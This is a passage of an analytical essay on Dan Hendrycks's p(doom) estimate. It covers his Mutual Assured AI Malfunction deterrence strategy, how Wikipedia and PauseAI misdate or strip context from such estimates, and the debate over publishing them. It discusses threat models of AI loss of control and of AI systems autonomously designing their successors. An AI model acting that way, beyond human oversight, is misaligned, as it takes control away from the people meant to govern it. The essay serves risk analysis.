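Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in both cases, and can threaten to sabotage it with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state that expects this may decide not to build it. Rivals don't need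 to agree on how likely loss of control is, so a general with a p(doom) of 2% could support the policy as readily as Hendrycks.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AIs carry out AI research and design their own successors. Besides deterrence, the strategy includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, for instance by tracking chips and protecting model weights. Competitiveness means that states should use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and should reduce their dependence on foreign chips.

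This changes his account of the race considerably. In 2023 he saw rivalry between states as the problem and cooperation as the solution, but in 2025 he welcomes a certain amount of competition and argues that rivalry provides some restraint, since each side slows the other down out of self-interest. The overview had quoted Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". MAIM addresses this limitation by aiming the threat at the project itself, because a recursion that never starts can't cause an accident.

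*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes *Superintelligence Strategy* but is partly sympathetic to it, describing deterrence as a promising alternative to racing that risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and a false alarm could then start a war. Deterrence would also probably slow AI progress rather than halt it for good.

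Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger of war comes from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A nuclear power that expected a rival to gain total dominance would consider attacking whether or not anyone had written a theory of deterrence. They want to make that impulse more predictable, with agreed steps of escalation, continuing talks about which activities would provoke sabotage, and inspections of data centres. They also advise states against protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. (The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and CAIS funds.)

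The reply is persuasive about the source of the danger, but less persuasive that the proposals would contain it. A government has good reasons to protect its AI from thieves and terrorists, and nonproliferation requires it to. It could guard its model weights while leaving its data centres exposed to attack, but its generals would have to accept that exposure for the sake of stability.

Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats of sabotage would still be useful, because they would make the project more expensive, steer it away from the riskiest methods and expose the state's intentions. They also doubt that a state facing such a response would continue regardless of the consequences.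 David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

They hope only to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify, and they see threats as a route to agreements rather than a substitute for them. They think wary rivals won't join voluntary halts unless somebody can detect and stop violations. So Hendrycks still supports the cooperation he called for in 2023, but he now expects states to need leverage over each other first.

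### His own estimate since 2023

Hendrycks does not appear to have publicly restated, revised or withdrawn his p(doom) between 2024 and 2026. He may have discussed it in an interview, possibly in the 20 March 2025 Lawfare podcast on *Superintelligence Strategy*, titled *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025).

In their 2025 work, Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if a recursion runs at full speed. They also reject the "doomer" outlook, which treats disaster as a foregone conclusion. Rejecting that outlook does not withdraw his estimate, since their judgement about loss of control depends on a full-speed recursion, which their strategy aims to prevent.

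The p(doom) this implies depends on how likely Hendrycks thinks such a recursion is. If "highly likely" meant 90% and he expected a full-throttle recursion with 95% probability, the risk of losing control by this route alone would be about 86%. If he instead thought deterrence would lower the chance of a recursion to 30%, the risk would be 27%.

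## How PauseAI, Wikipedia and others repeat the figure

Hendrycks may not have revisited his 2023 estimate, but other people still repeat it. Readers today will probably find it in a list of different people's p(doom) values.

### Wikipedia's date

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) includes a table of 39 people's estimates. The row for Hendrycks lists ">80%" with the date 7 December 2023 and a note that this is up from about 20% two years before. The editors cite a Fast Company article rather than Hendrycks's own statement.

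Their reference dates that article 12 July 2023. Somebody probably swapped the day and month, since Americans write 7 December as 12/7, which most other people read as 12 July. Best of AI's summary of the article, *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023), gives 7 December. That also fits with the New York Times publishing a piece on p(doom) on 6 December. The summary includes the estimates of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, but not Hendrycks's.

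So the date in the table is that of a magazine article published about eight months after Hendrycks made his estimate public. The error makes him look as if he grew more worried during 2023. He gave the figure of more than 80% before September, when he told TIME that an arms race would bring an 80% chance of catastrophe, but a reader of Wikipedia would conclude that he went above 80% three months after that. The reader would also date his earlier 20% estimate to the end of 2021 instead of the beginning.

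Other rows in Wikipedia's table have the same problem. Christiano published his estimates on 27 April 2023, but the table has 3 May, the date of a newspaper report. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in a 2011 interview. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives that year, but Wikipedia has 23 May 2025, the day an editor looked the interview up. Anyone who sorted the table by date to see how opinion had changed would be misled, by fourteen years in Legg's case.

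### PauseAI and the revolver

PauseAI links each percentage in its list to a source but shows no dates. It also leaves out Hendrycks's earlier estimate of 20%, so a reader can't tell that he changed his mind.

PauseAI had probably added Hendrycks to its list by May 2024. An undated draft of the list includes him and describes Jan Leike as alignment lead at OpenAI, a job Leike left that month. The draft also describes Emmett Shear as a former chief executive of OpenAI, so it can't be older than November 2023, when Shear held the post for a few days.

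In some ways the draft was more careful than the current list. It had a note explaining that the figure for Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, referred specifically to AI takeover, and another explaining that Hinton's was the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI went unregulated. PauseAI has since dropped both notes. The draft had no note on Hendrycks's figure.

Copying can also distort a qualification. Meindertsma attributed a 60% figure largely to "we can pause". Pause IA's French version, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, which also lists Hendrycks, changes this to 60% who "consider" that we can pause, as if the figure were a share of people polled.

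In the current English list, PauseAI ranks Hendrycks just below ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, and a fresh spin before every pull, a player has a 5/6 chance of surviving each one. The chance of dying within ten pulls is therefore:

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Nine pulls of the trigger would give about 81%, which is closer to Hendrycks's number. But he wrote "> 80%", and PauseAI has to treat that as a single number to rank it. If he meant 90%, his estimate belongs above the roulette line, between twelve and thirteen pulls.

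The comparison to Russian roulette shows how large the number is, and it suits a campaign for a pause because a player can stop after any pull of the trigger. But it also makes the estimate look firmer than it is. Anyone can calculate the odds of roulette by counting the chambers, whereas Hendrycks had to use his judgement. Losing at roulette also means death, while PauseAI's definition of doom includes an AI takeover that people might survive.

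### Other people's numbers

Wikipedia's editors add notes to some of the other estimates, and these are often more useful than the one beside Hendrycks's:

| Person | Estimate | What the note adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | >10% | human extinction within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | if somebody creates artificial superintelligence |
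| Paul Christiano | 50% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI; about 20% for extinction |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.9% or more | within the next 100 years |
| Dan Hendrycks | >80% | up from about 20% two years before |

The editors can hardly be blamed for this, because Hendrycks did not publish an outcome, a deadline or a condition for them to add.

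Hinton's row gives two kinds of estimate. His independent impression, based only on his own reasoning, is more than 50%, but his estimate falls to 10–20% once he takes other people's views into account. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the higher figure, and Axios only the lower. Hendrycks did not say which kind of estimate his was. If it was an independent impression, his estimate could have been much lower after he took other people's views into account.

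Seven of the 39 people in the table, including Hendrycks, give figures entirely above 80%. This is weak evidence of expert opinion, because people with striking views are more likely to publish a number, and the table also includes venture capitalists, journalists and a live streamer.

Surveys are better for that purpose. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%, so at least half said 5% or less, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up. Hendrycks's lower bound of 80% is more than five times the mean and sixteen times the median. Some of that gap may come from the question, because the researchers had to allow for the possibility that nobody builds dangerous AI within a century, while Hendrycks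 may have assumed that somebody would.

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament from late 2022 with 169 participants. In nearly every group, individual estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%. The highest group median was 4.75%. If Hendrycks had meant extinction by 2100, he would have been more pessimistic than almost everyone who took part. The definition matters here as well, since the tournament's domain experts gave 3% for an existential risk from AI and 12% for a catastrophe, according to a note in PauseAI's list.

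Newer forecasts are no closer to Hendrycks's estimate. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the AI forecasters used by the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These forecasts contradict his estimate if he expected mass death by 2050, but they have little bearing on it if he expected the gradual loss of control described in his natural selection paper.

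### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. National outlets covered this, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes Coxon's thread as dominating headlines and cable news.

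Other researchers also gave warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano gave no percentage in that statement.

Early coverage made little use of Hendrycks's figure. Axios listed estimates from Yampolskiy, Musk, Amodei, Hinton and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but not Hendrycks. The story was largely about people who fear what they or their colleagues are building, and the director of a safety nonprofit fits that less well.

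Shendruk did use it in her newsletter of 16 September, in a table of five people headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". The table lists Hendrycks at ">80%" without a date, so a reader would naturally take this for his current view, though it was more than three years old. Shendruk also defines doom as human extinction, which Hendrycks never specified. Hubinger's estimate changed in the retelling too, from "within the next decade" to "by 2030". This is a little awkward in an article about how careless such numbers are, but it also supports her argument.

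In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) says he went to Wikipedia's page after Hubinger's estimate went viral and found Amodei's 10–25% there. Other people who visited the page then will have seen Hendrycks's number with the December date.

Axios noted that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A person can arrive at 10% because they can't rule disaster out. Hendrycks's estimate of more than 80% can't be read that way, because it means he thinks disaster is much more likely than not, and he needs positive reasons for that.

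### Whether to publish such numbers at all

Many people who worry about AI dislike p(doom) too. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, shares the complaint that speakers leave the outcome, deadline and conditions undefined. He adds that people who quote different numbers may disagree about whether language models can become generally intelligent, or about how hard it is to align a superintelligence, and that they can't tell which from the numbers alone. A commenter on King's post imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both think humans will probably lose power to AI and probably won't die out, and they differ only over whether to call that doom.

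King also argues that giving explicit probabilities makes warnings less persuasive. Most people find such probabilities strange, so attaching one to a strange-sounding danger gives them two reasons to dismiss it. King adds that people concerned about AI now use high numbers to show they belong to the group, which gives them a motive to exaggerate.

Yudkowsky, whose own p(doom) is above 95%, makes similar complaints in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He points out that people with the same number may have completely different models of what will happen, and that most have no training in calibration. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Hendrycks partly answers that question in his later work on deterrence and chip controls, which is more useful to a government than ">80%".

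*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects that a single number hides whether people cannot prevent doom or merely will not. It also argues that the exact figure hardly matters for policy, because even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. If so, a shutdown was already justified when Hendrycks's estimate was 20%, before he raised it to above 80%.

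Sceptics about the danger object to the numbers for different reasons. Shendruk calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and worries that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake fraud. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise, though nobody has a record of predicting AI-caused extinctions. Hinton, who has given several such numbers, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

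Harford's objection would apply even to an accurate number. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast might have been useless, because the planners had not asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew Hendrycks's 80% was correct would still not know whether to prepare for engineered pathogens, a flash war or a slow handover of decisions to machines.

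People who defend giving numbers mainly argue that the alternatives are worse. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's thread, one person defends numerical ranges by arguing that people mean different things by words like "probably". Another thinks it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing the risk of AI takeover, but mostly uses conditional estimates, such as the risk if a responsible company has a three-year lead, to decide which safety work is worth doing. A commenter on King's post doubts that anyone can avoid probabilities for long, because someone who says only that AI is risky will be told that every technology is risky and will then have to explain how AI differs.

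Numbers also make it easier to hold people to account. If Hendrycks had written in 2023 that he was "very worried, and more than before", Cowen could not have asked what justified a figure above 80%, and nobody could have calculated how strong the evidence for such a change of mind needed to be. But numbers help in this way only if the lists preserve what the person said and when. Readers who see an undated ">80%" cannot tell whether Hendrycks has changed his mind since.
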